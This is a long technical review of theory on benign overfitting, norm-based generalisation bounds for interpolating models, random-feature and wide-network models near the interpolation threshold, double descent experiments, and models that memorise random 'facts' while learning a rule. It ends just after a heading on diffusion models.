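Learning theory usually derives guarantees from a norm through uniform convergence, which bounds the gap between the training error and the error on new data for every weight vector in a set at once. The bound therefore covers whichever vector training selects. An exact fit has zero training error, so the gap is its entire error on new data, which equals the test error plus σ² if the new responses are noisy. To explain benign overfitting, where the test error goes to zero, the bound must therefore approach σ², and a bound of 2σ² would not be enough.

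Zhou and colleagues examine a case in which overfitting is known to be benign. A fixed number of features with variance 1 carry the signal, and an unlimited number of weak features have a total variance T, which grows more slowly than n. The squared norm of the fit is about σ²n/T and the mean squared input length is about T. Substituting these values into the random-label bound gives

√(σ²n/T) × √(T/n) = σ,

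which does not shrink as n grows. The norm increases just fast enough to cancel the benefit of more samples.

A sharper calculation over the same set does not help, because Zhou and colleagues prove that the largest gap between training and test error among all weight vectors no longer than the minimum-norm fit goes to infinity. In the worst direction, the variance of the training data differs from the true variance by about √(T/n). The set contains weight vectors whose squared distance from the true weights along that direction is about n/T. Multiplying the two gives a gap that grows as √(n/T).

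Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter had objected more generally that uniform convergence may fail even over the smallest useful set, which contains only the typical outputs of the training algorithm. Zhou and colleagues prove a version of this for interpolators. The argument is simplest when the labels are pure noise. Reversing the sign of every input produces an equally likely data set, and an exact fit to it predicts −y for each original example with label y. Its error on the original training set is therefore 4σ², while its error on new data is close to σ². Any set that covers the typical fits contains a vector whose training and test errors differ by at least about 3σ².

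This vector is harmless because it has a high training error and a low error on new data, the reverse of overfitting. Zhou and colleagues therefore consider only weight vectors that fit the training data exactly, a restriction long used in the theory of noiseless learning. Among exact fits with norm at most c times the minimum, the largest error on new data tends to c²σ².

To see why, write any other exact fit as ŵ + v, where v is perpendicular to every training input. The squared length of v is at most (c² − 1) times that of ŵ. In directions perpendicular to the data, each unit of squared norm adds at most about T/n to the test error. The total increase is therefore

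(c² − 1) × (σ²n/T) × (T/n) = (c² − 1)σ².

An exact fit with a norm 10% above the minimum thus has an error of at most 1.21σ² in the limit. If its norm exceeds the minimum by a fixed amount, its test error still goes to zero, because the minimum goes to infinity. The bound depends on the norm relative to the minimum, not on its absolute size. Fits slightly above the minimum matter in practice because training rarely finds the exact minimum outside linear models.

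Mikhail Belkin had doubted in 2019 that uniform bounds with tight enough constants existed for interpolators. An earlier general bound for exact fits carried a factor of up to 200,000 log³n. For Gaussian data, *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* proves a bound whose factor tends to 1. Every exact fit of norm at most B has an error on new, noisy responses of at most about

B² Σⱼ sⱼ / n,

provided B is at least the norm of the true weights. The proof uses the Gaussian width of a set, which is the average, over random normal vectors, of the largest inner product between that vector and any member of the set. A finer version of the bound leaves the strongest features out of the sum, and it recovers the main conditions for benign overfitting.

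The bound is much less informative when the variances are equal. For 500 weights and 400 samples, it gives 12 × 500/400 = 15, while the actual error is 6 + 1 = 7. Substituting the formula for the norm gives r² + σ²γ/(γ − 1), where γ = p/n. This is always larger than r² + σ², the error of a model that predicts zero, so the bound cannot show that the fit beats this model, even though with r² = 10 and σ² = 1 the fit does so for every γ above 1.11. The bound exceeds the actual error by the signal part of the squared norm, which it counts as error.

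The finer version has a different problem at finite size. In the example with 100 strong and 10,000 weak features, 1,000 samples and no signal, the sum over all features gives a bound of about 990σ². Leaving out the strong features reduces the leading term to 0.99σ², close to the actual error of 1.22σ². But the correction factor depends on the square root of 100/1,000 times a constant, and the proof shows only that this constant is at most 66. With a constant of 66, the theorem does not apply at this sample size, so it is more useful for explaining the limit than for predicting the error of an individual fit.

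Peter Bartlett and Philip Long raised another objection by proving that no tight bound on the excess error can depend only on the fitted model and the sample size. *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* answers that the bounds they rule out use neither the training error nor the noise level. A bound restricted to exact fits uses the training error, since it requires that error to be zero, and it limits the total error on new data rather than the excess over σ².

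*Benign Overfitting Property of the Minimum ℓ_q-norm Interpolant Estimator in Regression Problem* (Adamczak, Lecué and colleagues, 2026) gives the norm a smaller role. It divides the features into a part that estimates the signal and a part that absorbs the noise. The weights on the first part have a fairly small norm, and ordinary uniform convergence works there. The weights on the second part have a large norm, so the proof instead uses the near-Euclidean geometry of high-dimensional random data. On this account, a small norm explains how the model learns the signal, but the fitted noise is harmless because of the features.

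### The choice of norm

All these comparisons use the Euclidean norm, but other training methods minimise other norms. Below, p and r are exponents and d is the number of weights. The ℓp norm of w is (Σⱼ|wⱼ|ᵖ)¹ᐟᵖ, so p = 2 gives the Euclidean norm and p = 1 gives the sum of absolute values. Minimising the norm with p near 1 favours fits with a few large weights.

Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Closed-form ℓ_r norm scaling with data for overparameterized linear regression*, derive how the ℓr norm of the minimum-ℓp fit changes with the number of samples n, for 1 < p ≤ 2 and r between 1 and p. They assume independent Gaussian features of equal variance and let the number of features d grow in proportion to n. They find two regimes, separated by a sample size n* that they call the elbow.

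The fitted weights are roughly proportional to each feature's total correlation with the labels, raised to the power 1/(p − 1). This correlation grows like n for features with a nonzero true weight, while for irrelevant features it is random and of order √n. For p = 2 the power is 1, but for p = 1.5 it is 2, so the fit exaggerates the differences between features.

Below the elbow, the irrelevant features dominate because there are so many of them, and most of the norms grow with n. If only one true weight is nonzero, all of them grow like √n at fixed d. Above the elbow, the relevant features dominate. An irrelevant weight is then smaller than a relevant one by a factor of n^(1/(2(p−1))), but the number of irrelevant weights is proportional to n, which multiplies their combined ℓr norm by n^(1/r). Their contribution relative to the relevant weights therefore scales as

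n^(1/r − 1/(2(p−1))).

The ℓr norm of the fit levels off when r is above the threshold r* = 2(p − 1), where the exponent is negative, and keeps growing when r is below it, where the exponent is positive. For p = 1.75, r* is 1.5, so the ℓ1 norm grows as the cube root of n while the ℓ1.6 norm levels off. For p below 1.5, r* is below 1, so every norm in the family eventually levels off. For p = 2, there is no elbow as n varies.

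Zhang and Louis tested this with d = 50,000, noise of standard deviation 0.1 and a single nonzero true weight. For p = 1.5 they predicted an elbow near 1,400 samples, and the norm curve bent near there. For p = 1.9 all the fits stayed below the elbow, and their norms grew roughly as √n. When they spread the same signal over 50 weights, the elbow moved to a larger sample size, as predicted. The theorem lets d grow with n, but the experiment holds d fixed, so it tests the position of the elbow more directly than the growth rates above it.

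Zhang and Louis also trained diagonal linear networks, in which each effective weight is a product of parameters from successive layers. Starting these networks from tiny parameters favours sparse fits, and starting from larger ones favours Euclidean fits. They matched starting scales of 0.00102, 0.0664 and 0.229 to exponents p of 1.1, 1.5 and 1.9, without using the training data. The norms showed the same elbows and plateaus as the explicit minimum-ℓp fits. This agreement is empirical and depends on the learning rate. With noisy labels and the smallest starting scale, larger learning rates increased the ℓ1.1 norm and moved the elbow to a larger sample size, but without noise they made almost no difference.

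Two researchers who measure different norms of the same models could therefore disagree about whether the weights blow up. A norm that levels off is more stable, but that alone does not make it a better predictor of test error. Zhang and Louis do not derive a bound on test error from their result.

The norm that training minimises also affects how many weak features a model needs to absorb noise. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* gives sufficient conditions for benign overfitting with norms of any exponent p above 1. Apart from logarithmic factors, these conditions require the number of equally weak features to be much larger than n for p = 2, n^1.5 for p = 1.5, and n^5.5 for p = 1.1.

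At p = 1, benign overfitting can fail completely. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* gives a counterexample with one strong feature and more than 2n·2ⁿ weak ones, where every feature takes only two values, of opposite sign. For a suitable noise distribution, the test error is at least σ²(log n)/9 with probability at least 1/5. With so many features, every pattern of signs across the n examples is likely to appear. The ℓ1 norm needed to fit a set of residuals is then proportional to the largest residual, so one extreme label can determine the weight on the strong feature. With Gaussian features of the same variances, the norm needed is approximately proportional to the Euclidean length of the residuals, and overfitting is benign. The counterexample needs exponentially many features, so it rules out a general guarantee but doesn't show that failure is common.

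Minimizing the ℓ1 norm does not always give the lowest test error, even when the true weights are sparse. Adamczak and colleagues describe a result by Donhauser and colleagues for n² Gaussian features of equal variance and a single nonzero true weight. The test error of the minimum-ℓ1 fit falls only as σ²/log n, while that of the minimum-ℓp fit with p slightly above 1 falls approximately as σ²/n, up to logarithmic factors. The ℓ1 norm helps find the one relevant weight, but it also concentrates the fitted noise in too few weights.

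The units of the features cause a further problem for any norm used alone. Halving every feature doubles the weights of the minimum-norm fit but leaves its predictions unchanged. Hu and Hodgkinson (2026), in *A Regularization-Sharpness Tradeoff for Linear Interpolators*, study a criterion that adds a second term. For the Euclidean norm it is

log‖ŵ‖² + (1/n) log det(XXᵀ) − log n,

where X is the matrix of training features. The first term is the regularisation term. The determinant measures sharpness, meaning how much the training loss rises when the weights change slightly. Halving the features adds log 4 to the first term and subtracts log 4 from the second, so the criterion does not change. It comes from an approximation to the probability that a Bayesian model assigns to the training labels.

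Hu and Hodgkinson computed the criterion for random Fourier features (random sines and cosines of the inputs) on eight data sets. As the model grew beyond the threshold, the norm term fell for the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ3 norms. The sharpness term rose for ℓ2 and ℓ3 but fell for ℓ1. The rank correlation between the criterion and the test error was between 0.93 and 1 on seven data sets, and between 0.78 and 0.85 on the eighth, a set of facial temperature measurements.

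These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear, because the Euclidean norm term had a rank correlation of −1.000 with model size on every data set. Wherever test error also falls steadily with size, the norm alone would rank the models as well as the criterion does. A more demanding test used polynomial features of the temperature data, which predicted poorly. In that test, the criterion did not keep falling as the model grew, and Hu and Hodgkinson report that it followed the test error. For norms with exponents above 2, the criterion exists only up to a maximum model size, which is three weights per sample for the ℓ3 norm.

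## Random features and deep networks near the interpolation threshold

The formulas so far assume a linear model with fixed features. Training changes a neural network's features, so the formulas do not apply directly. They do extend to two simplified kinds of network whose outputs are linear in the trained weights.

### From linear models to wide networks

A random-feature model is a network with one hidden layer in which training changes only the output weights. Each feature is a nonlinear function φ of the input x, with inner weights wⱼ that stay at their random starting values:

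f(x) = (1/√p) Σⱼ aⱼ φ(x, wⱼ).

The output is linear in the p weights aⱼ, so the ridgeless fit is again the shortest vector a that matches the training labels. As p grows, the model approaches a kernel method, which predicts from the similarity K(x, x′) between inputs, defined here as the average of φ(x, w)φ(x′, w) over random w.

The other is the lazily trained network, in which all the layers train but the weights stay close to their starting values θ₀. A first-order expansion then describes its output:

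f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀).

The features of this linear model are the derivatives of the output with respect to each weight at the start of training, and the corresponding kernel is called the neural tangent kernel. With a suitable scaling of the weights, this kernel stays constant during training in the limit of infinite width.

*Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Johannsen, 2026) measured how far the weights of real four-layer networks moved during training on 5,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The distance moved, as a fraction of the length of the starting weight vector, was 0.94 at width 32, 0.35 at width 256 and 0.08 at width 4,096. Each doubling of the width reduced it by about 30%, as the theory predicts. Johannsen concludes that even the widest network, with 36.8 million parameters, had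 not fully reached the linear regime.

Huang and Deng explain that a constant kernel cannot represent how a network's internal features reorganise during training. Width alone does not guarantee a constant kernel. Dividing the output by the number of neurons instead of its square root, with a matching change in the learning rate, makes the neurons move substantially even in very wide networks. *From Approximation to Emergence* adds that the ridgeless formula omits any input structure that deep networks exploit.

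### Random features diverge even without label noise

In the linear model with every relevant feature included, the norm stays finite at the threshold if the labels contain no noise. In a random-feature model it diverges anyway. Describe the target as a sum of uncorrelated components with variance 1 and coefficients θₖ, and let sₖ measure how strongly component k appears in the random features. For p > n, Wang and colleagues find that the squared norm of the ridgeless fit tends to

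[p/(p − n)] × [Σₖ θₖ²/(sₖ + λ*) + σ²/λ*],

where λ* is the implicit ridge for n samples, calculated as before but from the values sₖ. The second bracket is the squared norm in the limit of infinitely many random features. A finite number of features multiplies both the signal part and the noise part by p/(p − n), so setting σ² to zero does not remove the divergence.

A short calculation for Gaussian features shows where the factor comes from. The values of one feature at the n training inputs form a random vector whose covariance matrix K contains the similarities between those inputs. Let Z be the n × p matrix of all feature values divided by √p. The squared norm of the ridgeless fit is yᵀ(ZZᵀ)⁻¹y. Averaging over the random features gives

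yᵀK⁻¹y × p/(p − n − 1).

The term 1/(p − n − 1) also appeared in the equal-variance calculation. The labels enter only through yᵀK⁻¹y, which is positive whenever any label is nonzero, even without label noise.

Unlike in the linear case, random features usually cannot express the whole target. The part they miss acts as noise, as omitted features do in a linear model. If the target is a combination of the p random features, the norm stays finite.

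For an example, take 200 components of equal strength, 100 samples, a total signal of 10 and no label noise. The infinite-size formulas give:

| Random features p | Squared norm | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.3 | 15 |
| 90 | 44 | 55 |
| 110 | 55 | 55 |
| 200 | 10 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 5.6 | 5.6 |

A model that always predicts zero has a test error of 10. The ridgeless fit with 110 features has more than five times that error, even though every training label is correct. With more than 200 features, the fit has a lower error than the zero model, and its error approaches 5 as p grows.

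Wang and colleagues prove that the noise part of the norm formula is accurate for finite n and p when the model includes a small explicit penalty. They expect a similar result for the signal part but do not prove it.

### The implicit ridge from a finite number of features

The implicit ridge λ* arises because there are fewer samples than components. A shortage of features creates another implicit ridge. Jacot, Simsek and colleagues (2020) derive it for Gaussian random features in *Implicit Regularization of Random Feature Models*. They keep the training set fixed and average the predictions over many random draws of the features. The average is close to the prediction of kernel ridge regression with a larger penalty than the one the user chose.

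Let dᵢ be the eigenvalues of K on the training set, λ the chosen penalty and λ̃ the effective one, both measured as amounts added to these eigenvalues. Then

Σᵢ dᵢ/(dᵢ + λ̃) = p(1 − λ/λ̃).

The left side is the effective dimension of the training data at λ̃. When λ goes to zero with fewer features than samples, the effective dimension equals p and λ̃ stays positive. If all the eigenvalues equal 1, λ̃ is n/p − 1, which is 1 at p = n/2 and 0.11 at p = 0.9n. With at least as many features as samples, λ̃ goes to zero, and the average prediction equals that of the ridgeless kernel method.

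The average prediction therefore has no peak at p = n. The peak comes from individual models scattering around the average. Once we know a feature's values at the training inputs, its value at a new input x still has a random part, with some variance v(x). The prediction adds p such random parts with weights aⱼ/√p, so for given feature values on the training set, its variance is

‖a‖² v(x)/p.

In this model, the squared weight norm determines how much predictions differ between models that agree on the training data. Averaging m independent models divides the prediction variance by m. The squared norm grows as 1/(p − n), so as p approaches n, more models are needed to keep the variance of the average constant.

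A small explicit penalty has a large effect at the threshold. With equal eigenvalues of 1 and p = n, λ̃ is about √λ, so a penalty of 0.0001 acts like one of 0.01. Jacot and colleagues' norm formula includes the rate at which λ̃ changes with λ. Above the threshold, this rate tends to p/(p − n) as λ goes to zero, the factor Wang and colleagues found. At p = n and λ = 0.0001, the rate is about 50, so the norm is large but finite.

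Jacot and colleagues tested the theory on 100 MNIST images of sevens and nines. The error of the average prediction closely matched that of kernel ridge regression with penalty λ̃. The constant in their error bound grows without limit as λ goes to zero, so with no penalty and fewer features than samples, only the experiments support the match.

### Geiger's experiments on deep networks

Geiger, Jacot and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning*, looked for the same divergence in networks in which every layer is trained. The networks had five hidden layers and were trained to tell even from odd digits in 10,000 MNIST images, each reduced to its first ten principal components (the directions in which the images vary most). Each training step used the whole data set, and training ran for up to two million steps with no explicit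 penalty.

The loss was the squared hinge loss, ½ max(0, 1 − y·f(x))². Like the logistic loss, it penalises small margins, but it is exactly zero once every margin reaches 1, so training can stop at finite weights.

Geiger and colleagues define N* as the smallest number of parameters N at which training reaches the lowest possible loss. They call the change at N* a jamming transition, after the point where loose grains lock into a rigid packing. N* can depend on the training procedure, so counting parameters and examples is not enough to determine it.

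The test error, averaged over 20 runs, rose to a cusp at N* and then fell slowly as the networks grew. Stopping training early flattened the cusp. Averaging the outputs of 20 networks with different random starting weights also flattened it, and made the test error almost constant above N*. Most of the improvement from larger networks in this experiment therefore came from smaller differences between runs, as in the random-feature model.

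#### Why the outputs should grow as 1/(N − N*)

The argument for a divergence concerns the size of the network's outputs, ‖f‖, measured as a root mean square over inputs. Suppose first that ‖f‖ is held fixed. Requiring a larger margin makes the data harder to fit, so the network needs more parameters. What matters is the ratio of the required margin to the output size, which is 1/‖f‖ for a margin of 1. If the number of parameters needed increases smoothly from N* as this ratio increases from zero, then for small ratios

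N ≈ N* + B/‖f‖,

with B a constant. A network only slightly larger than N* can satisfy the margins only by making its outputs large:

‖f‖ ≈ B/(N − N*).

The norm of the linear classifiers discussed earlier follows the same inverse law and is proportional to 1/(capacity − load). The smoothness assumption is unproved for deep networks, though Geiger and colleagues note that it holds for the perceptron.

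To test the prediction, they plotted ‖f‖² against the distance from N* on logarithmic axes. The points followed a line of slope −2, as the formula requires. Longer training made the growth steeper close to N*, while shorter training cut it off. However, they adjusted N* by hand to make the curves straight, and elsewhere they describe fits that estimate an exponent and the location of the singularity together as "rather sloppy". The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the outputs grow rapidly near N*, but weaker evidence for the exact exponent.

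It also does not show that the peak requires a growing norm. Geiger and colleagues point out that perceptrons have a cusp in test error at their own threshold, even though the analysis usually fixes their norm.

For the cross-entropy loss, the multi-class version of the logistic loss, they expect the outputs to grow without limit at every N above N*, but only logarithmically in training time. A training run of ordinary length would instead show a blurred peak near N*.

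#### The exponent for the square loss

Geiger and colleagues compare their result with linear networks under the square loss, and quote an output norm for these that grows as |N − P|⁻², where P is the number of training examples. This disagrees with the known formula, in which the squared norm grows as 1/|N − P| when the features have equal variances, so the norm grows as |N − P|^(−1/2). Halving the distance to the threshold then multiplies the norm by about 1.4, whereas the quoted exponent would multiply it by 4.

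The exact training dynamics of the linear model confirm the smaller exponent. Li and Goldenfeld (2026), in *Broken Ergodicity and the Violation of the Fluctuation–Dissipation Theorem Lead to Generalization*, find that the test error diverges with exponent 1 on both sides of the threshold. The squared norm also diverges with exponent 1, so the exponent for the norm is again one half. The reciprocal of the smallest eigenvalue grows with exponent 2, but few eigenvalues lie that close to zero, so the average of the reciprocals grows only with exponent 1.

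Geiger and colleagues were right that the hinge loss and the square loss have different exponents. But the correct exponent for the square loss is one half, so the predicted growth is steeper under the hinge loss, not gentler.

#### Far above the threshold

Random initialization separately explains the slow improvement of large networks. In a network with layers of width h, the number of parameters N is roughly proportional to h². The neural tangent kernel at the start of training is a sum over many random neurons and fluctuates by about 1/√h, or N^(−1/4). These fluctuations carry over to the trained outputs and shift the decision boundary. A small shift raises the test error in proportion to its square, so the excess error should fall as N^(−1/2). When Geiger and colleagues fitted the exponent to their data, they found −0.42.

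They also trained convolutional networks, a standard design for images, on the ten-class image set CIFAR-10. The transition occurred at 24 to 28 filters per layer. Networks with 40 to 64 filters had average accuracies of about 67% to 72%, but averaging the outputs of 20 of them raised accuracy to 80.5% to 80.7%. Single networks at the largest widths reached only about 77.5%. Geiger and colleagues suggest that networks of moderate size may benefit from changes in the kernel during training, which occur when a network learns features. If so, the fixed-kernel theory explains why averaging helps but not why an average of moderate networks can beat a very wide one.

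### Starting weights and training time

Deep networks start from random nonzero weights, and in an overparameterised linear model the effect of that choice is permanent, because gradient descent never changes the part of the weights outside the span of the data. For features of variance 1, let v be the squared length of the starting weights and r² that of the true weights. In the notation used earlier, the limiting test error from Li and Goldenfeld for γ = p/n above 1 is

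(1 − 1/γ)(r² + v) + σ²γ/(γ − 1).

With ten weights per sample, 90% of v remains in the test error no matter how long training lasts. If r² = v = 5 and σ² = 1, the error is about 10.1, compared with 5.6 when the starting weights are zero. Averaging many models with independent starting weights cancels the error those weights add, so in this setting averaging helps even far from the threshold. Averaging does not remove the error from label noise, because all the models are trained on the same labels.

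Li and Goldenfeld also calculate the path training takes to this limit, and their simulations with 1,000 examples agree with the calculated curves for both training and test error. The calculation confirms that early stopping keeps the peak finite in the linear model, and Geiger's measurements at different training times show similar behaviour in a deep network.

### Approximate Bayesian sampling removes the peak

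In a more recent experiment, described in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, Jiaxuan Cheng and Addison Spiegel compare ordinary training with an approximation to Bayesian prediction. A Bayesian predictor averages the predictions of many sets of weights instead of using just one. A set counts for more in the average the better it explains the training labels and the more plausible it was beforehand. Cheng and Spiegel approximate this average by adding random noise to every training step, so that the weights keep moving among plausible values.

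They trained five-layer convolutional networks of many widths on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, after replacing either 20% or all of the labels with random ones. At each width they compared eight ordinary training runs, which used no weight penalty, with eight sampling runs. All runs lasted 200,000 steps. They averaged the sampler's predicted class probabilities over ten sets of weights from each run. Their main measure was cross-entropy on new images with labels corrupted in the same way.

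At both levels of label noise, ordinary training produced a clear peak near the interpolation threshold, while the sampler had no pronounced peak. The difference was largest with fully random labels. At width 14, where the network has about 76,000 weights, the average cross-entropy was 8.659 for ordinary training and 2.303 for the sampler. The sampler's loss is almost exactly log 10, the loss from giving each of the ten classes a probability of 10%, and no predictor can do better on random labels. The ordinary networks' loss was almost four times as high because they made confident predictions about random labels.

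Random labels also make the results easier to interpret. Cheng and Spiegel bound the excess test loss by a sum of four terms, one of which measures the mismatch between the true distribution and the best the network can represent. A network can represent uniform guessing exactly by setting its last layer to zero, so this term is zero with random labels. The peak remained, which supports their view that much of it comes from using one fitted set of weights instead of averaging over the plausible ones.

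However, the comparison changes more than the averaging. The sampler uses a Gaussian prior on the weights, which penalizes their squared distance from the prior's mean. The added noise also keeps the weights from settling on an exact fit. Either the prior or the noise could remove a peak, as a ridge penalty does in the linear model.

Another test averaged ordinary training runs without the sampler. With 20% random labels, the classification error no longer rose from width 8 to width 10 once the average included at least 32 networks. With fully random labels, averaging 16 networks shrank the peak but did not remove it. Averaging alone therefore accounts for part of the difference, though these networks used a different normalisation method from the main comparison.

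Longer runs and smaller steps changed the sampler's loss by at most 0.019, but Cheng and Spiegel do not claim that the sampler had converged to the true Bayesian answer. They measured test loss, so their results do not show whether the weight norm or the output norm diverges.

### Width sweeps without a clear peak

Other recent experiments show no peak. In a second experiment, Johannsen trained fully connected networks on 10,000 MNIST images with correct labels. The networks reached 100% training accuracy at width 32, with 27,562 parameters. Test accuracy rose from 89.7% at width 8 to 95.4% at width 32 and about 96.9% at width 512, without a dip near the threshold. *Penalizing Localized Dirichlet Energies in Low Rank Tensor Products* (2026) reports a similar pattern for networks with one hidden layer trained on MNIST sets of several sizes. Once training error was negligible, test error fell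 steadily as width increased.

Johannsen does report a peak for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, but the evidence for it is weak:

| Channels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 39.8% | 32.9% |
| 8 | 45.8% | 27.6% |
| 16 | 90.7% | 56.1% |
| 32 | 100% | 65.8% |
| 96 | 99.9% | 72.0% |

The lowest test accuracy occurs at 8 channels, where the networks fit less than half of the training labels. The standard deviation across the five runs there is 17.5 percentage points, so the dip could easily reflect a few unsuccessful runs. The networks first reach an exact fit between 16 and 32 channels, and test accuracy rises across that range.

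These results do not contradict Geiger's. Geiger and colleagues used ten numbers per image, trained for up to two million steps and studied network sizes close to the transition. Johannsen used whole images, trained for 60 to 80 passes through the data and doubled the width from one network to the next, which roughly doubled the number of parameters. A narrow peak could fall between two of these widths, and the shorter training would make it lower. Correct labels also leave less noise to amplify, although the random-feature model shows that a peak can occur without noisy labels.

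No theorem shows which of these conditions matter most. Huang and Deng describe the link between the threshold and a phase transition as a useful analogy for deep nonlinear networks, since a complete theory is still lacking. Recent proofs track training and test error together in some cases of benign overfitting. In those cases, whether overfitting is harmful depends on the sample size and signal-to-noise ratio, not just on the number of parameters per example.

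### Does the peak matter in practice?

*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* argues that the peak occurs mostly in laboratory settings, and suggests that early stopping and other regularisation hide it in language models. Studies of vision transformers, a common type of image model, generally do not find a peak either. Parameter count may also be a poor measure of a nonlinear model's complexity, in which case a peak plotted against it has no general meaning.

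Training that uses each example only once is another reason not to expect a peak. The interpolation threshold exists because a model trains repeatedly on the same examples until it fits them exactly. In a single pass, every step uses new data, so the model has no fixed set of labels to fit.

But many models do train repeatedly on the same data. Li and Goldenfeld describe double descent as universal in that setting and cite work on language models and protein-structure prediction as examples. These citations show that the effect extends beyond small image classifiers, but not that it is common in large models under normal training.

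The lack of a peak under penalties or early stopping also agrees with the theory, because both limit the norm at the threshold. A missing peak would cast doubt on the theory if training were long and unpenalised, the labels were noisy, and the model sizes were closely spaced around the threshold. The universal-compression experiment meets most of these conditions, and its ordinary training runs have a peak.

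*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* does not recommend abandoning research on double descent, which it credits with new measures of model complexity, better rules for setting learning rates in different layers, and a reassessment of memorisation and the bias-variance trade-off. It objects to explanations that apply only to the peak. The variance calculation for random features is more general, since it also predicts how much averaging several models will help at sizes well away from the threshold.

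## Memorising and generalising in the same model

At a load of 0.5, a ridgeless linear model fits its training labels exactly, whether the labels follow a rule or are random. The interpolation threshold is therefore only a limit on how much data the model can fit. Testing whether the model has also learned a rule requires measuring both its recall of the training data and its accuracy on new data.

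### A task with rules and facts

Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, define a task that requires a model to both memorise and generalise. Each input x is a list of d independent standard normal numbers. With probability 1 − ε, the example follows the rule, and its label is the sign of xᵀw\*, where w\* is a fixed vector. With probability ε, the example is a "fact", and its label is +1 or −1 at random, so a model can only memorise it. The training data doesn't mark which examples are facts.

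The memorisation error is the fraction of training facts that the trained model labels incorrectly. The generalisation error is the fraction of new inputs for which the model's label differs from the one given by the rule. Guessing gives an error of 50% on both. During training the facts are ordinary label noise, so the task differs from earlier work on benign overfitting only in the scoring, which requires the model to recall the noisy labels rather than merely allowing it to fit them.

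#### Linear regression recalls every fact up to a load of 1

A linear model with d weights has load α = n/d. Under the square loss, the ridgeless fit can match any labels up to the interpolation threshold at α = 1, so it recalls every fact up to that load, whatever ε is.

The norm diverges at the same load. A linear function of the inputs can explain a fraction g = (2/π)(1 − ε)² of the variance of the labels, and the rest acts as noise. The earlier equal-variance formulas then apply with r² = g and σ² = 1 − g. Even at ε = 0 some noise remains, because the sign of a linear function is not itself linear. For ε = 0.1, the equations of Farné and colleagues give these values for the ridgeless fit:

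| Load α | Squared norm | Memorisation error | Generalisation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.74 | 0 | 36% |
| 0.9 | 4.8 | 0 | 40% |
| 1 | infinite | 0 | 50% |
| 1.1 | 5.4 | 0.001% | 40% |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 5% | 30% |
| 5 | 0.64 | 38% | 14% |

At the threshold, the model recalls every fact but does no better than guessing on new inputs. Just above the threshold, at a load of 1.1, the fit no longer matches the labels exactly, but its predictions still have the correct sign for all but about one fact in 100,000. The norm is a poor guide to what the model has learned. It is similar at loads of 0.5 and 5, although the first model recalls every fact and the second has learned the rule much better. As in the earlier examples, small singular values cause both peaks, so the peak in the norm accompanies the loss of exact fitting but does not cause it.

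The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − margin), requires only that each margin be at least 1. Its threshold depends on ε, the fraction of labels that are random. It is 2 when all the labels are random and about 3.8 when 10% are, and it grows as (2π²/3ε)^(1/3) as ε goes to zero.

#### Nonlinear kernels recall the facts at any sample size

Farné and colleagues also study kernel methods, the limit of random-feature models with infinitely many features. Here α is still the number of samples per input dimension, but it is no longer the load. At every α, any kernel with a nonlinear part recalls every fact as the penalty goes to zero.

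For large d, only two properties of the kernel matter, the strength μ₁² of its linear part and the strength μ\*² of its nonlinear part. Different inputs are almost perpendicular, so the nonlinear part's only important effect is to add μ\*² to each input's similarity with itself. It therefore acts as a ridge penalty, like the weak features in the earlier examples. Under the square loss, predictions on new inputs are as accurate as those of linear ridge regression with a penalty of (λ + μ\*²)/μ₁². At the training inputs, the nonlinear part adds the difference between the linear prediction and the label.

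The best total penalty is

λ + μ\*² = μ₁² (π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1).

If μ\*² is smaller than the right-hand side, the best generalisation requires a positive explicit penalty λ, which worsens recall. If the two are equal, the ridgeless fit recalls every fact and generalises as well as any of these kernels can with any penalty. If μ\*² is larger, the nonlinear part regularises too strongly. The best penalty is then zero, so recall is perfect, but the generalisation error is higher than it needs to be. Farné and colleagues consider only positive penalties, so they do not test whether a negative one would help.

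The ideal ratio μ\*²/μ₁² depends on the fraction of facts ε but not on the number of samples. It is 0.57 without facts, 0.94 for ε = 0.1 and 5.3 for ε = 0.5. The next table uses ε = 0.1 and α = 2.22. The erf and ReLU kernels are named after the activation functions of the corresponding random features.

| Model | Memorisation error, λ → 0 | Generalisation error, λ → 0 | Memorisation error, best λ | Generalisation error, best λ |
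|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 20% | 22.9% | 24% | 20.8% |
| erf kernel | 0 | 22.1% | 17% | 20.8% |
| ReLU kernel | 0 | 21.2% | 1.3% | 20.8% |
| Kernel with the ideal ratio | 0 | 20.8% | 0 | 20.8% |

Achieving perfect recall raises the generalisation error by 1.3 percentage points with the erf kernel, by 0.4 with the ReLU kernel and not at all with the ideal kernel. The lowest generalisation error that any method could reach on these data is 20.1%. The pattern is similar under the hinge loss, except that no kernel achieves both perfect recall and the lowest generalisation error.

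With more data, the error added by recall becomes negligible compared with the total generalisation error. For large α, the generalisation error under the square loss is about 0.31/√α when ε = 0.1, for every kernel and every fixed penalty. The best possible method's error falls faster, as 1/α. Farné and colleagues leave open whether any neural network can reach that rate while also recalling the facts.

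The weight norm has no transition in these kernel models. The nonlinear part adds μ\*² to the diagonal of the matrix of similarities between training inputs, so no eigenvalue of that matrix falls much below μ\*². The squared norm of the ridgeless fit is therefore at most about n/μ\*², and a model can learn the rule and the facts together without the norm diverging at any α.

#### The same task with photographs

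Farné and colleagues built a version of the task from CIFAR-10, with true labels for cats and dogs and random labels for automobiles. With a fixed kernel and 20% facts, the trade-off remained. The kernel width that generalised best was different with a tuned penalty than without one.

They then trained convolutional networks on 6,144 images, 1,228 of them randomly labelled automobiles. After training, they froze each network's features and refitted only the last linear layer with a range of ridge penalties. With random, untrained features, the penalty that gave the best test accuracy made the model get many of the facts wrong. With features from a trained two-layer network, it got fewer wrong, and with features from a trained four-layer network, it got every fact right. The experiment shows that learned features can remove a conflict between test accuracy and memorising the facts that the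 tested fixed features could not. It does not show that depth alone is responsible, and it compares errors, not weight norms.

### Diffusion models can overfit without copying

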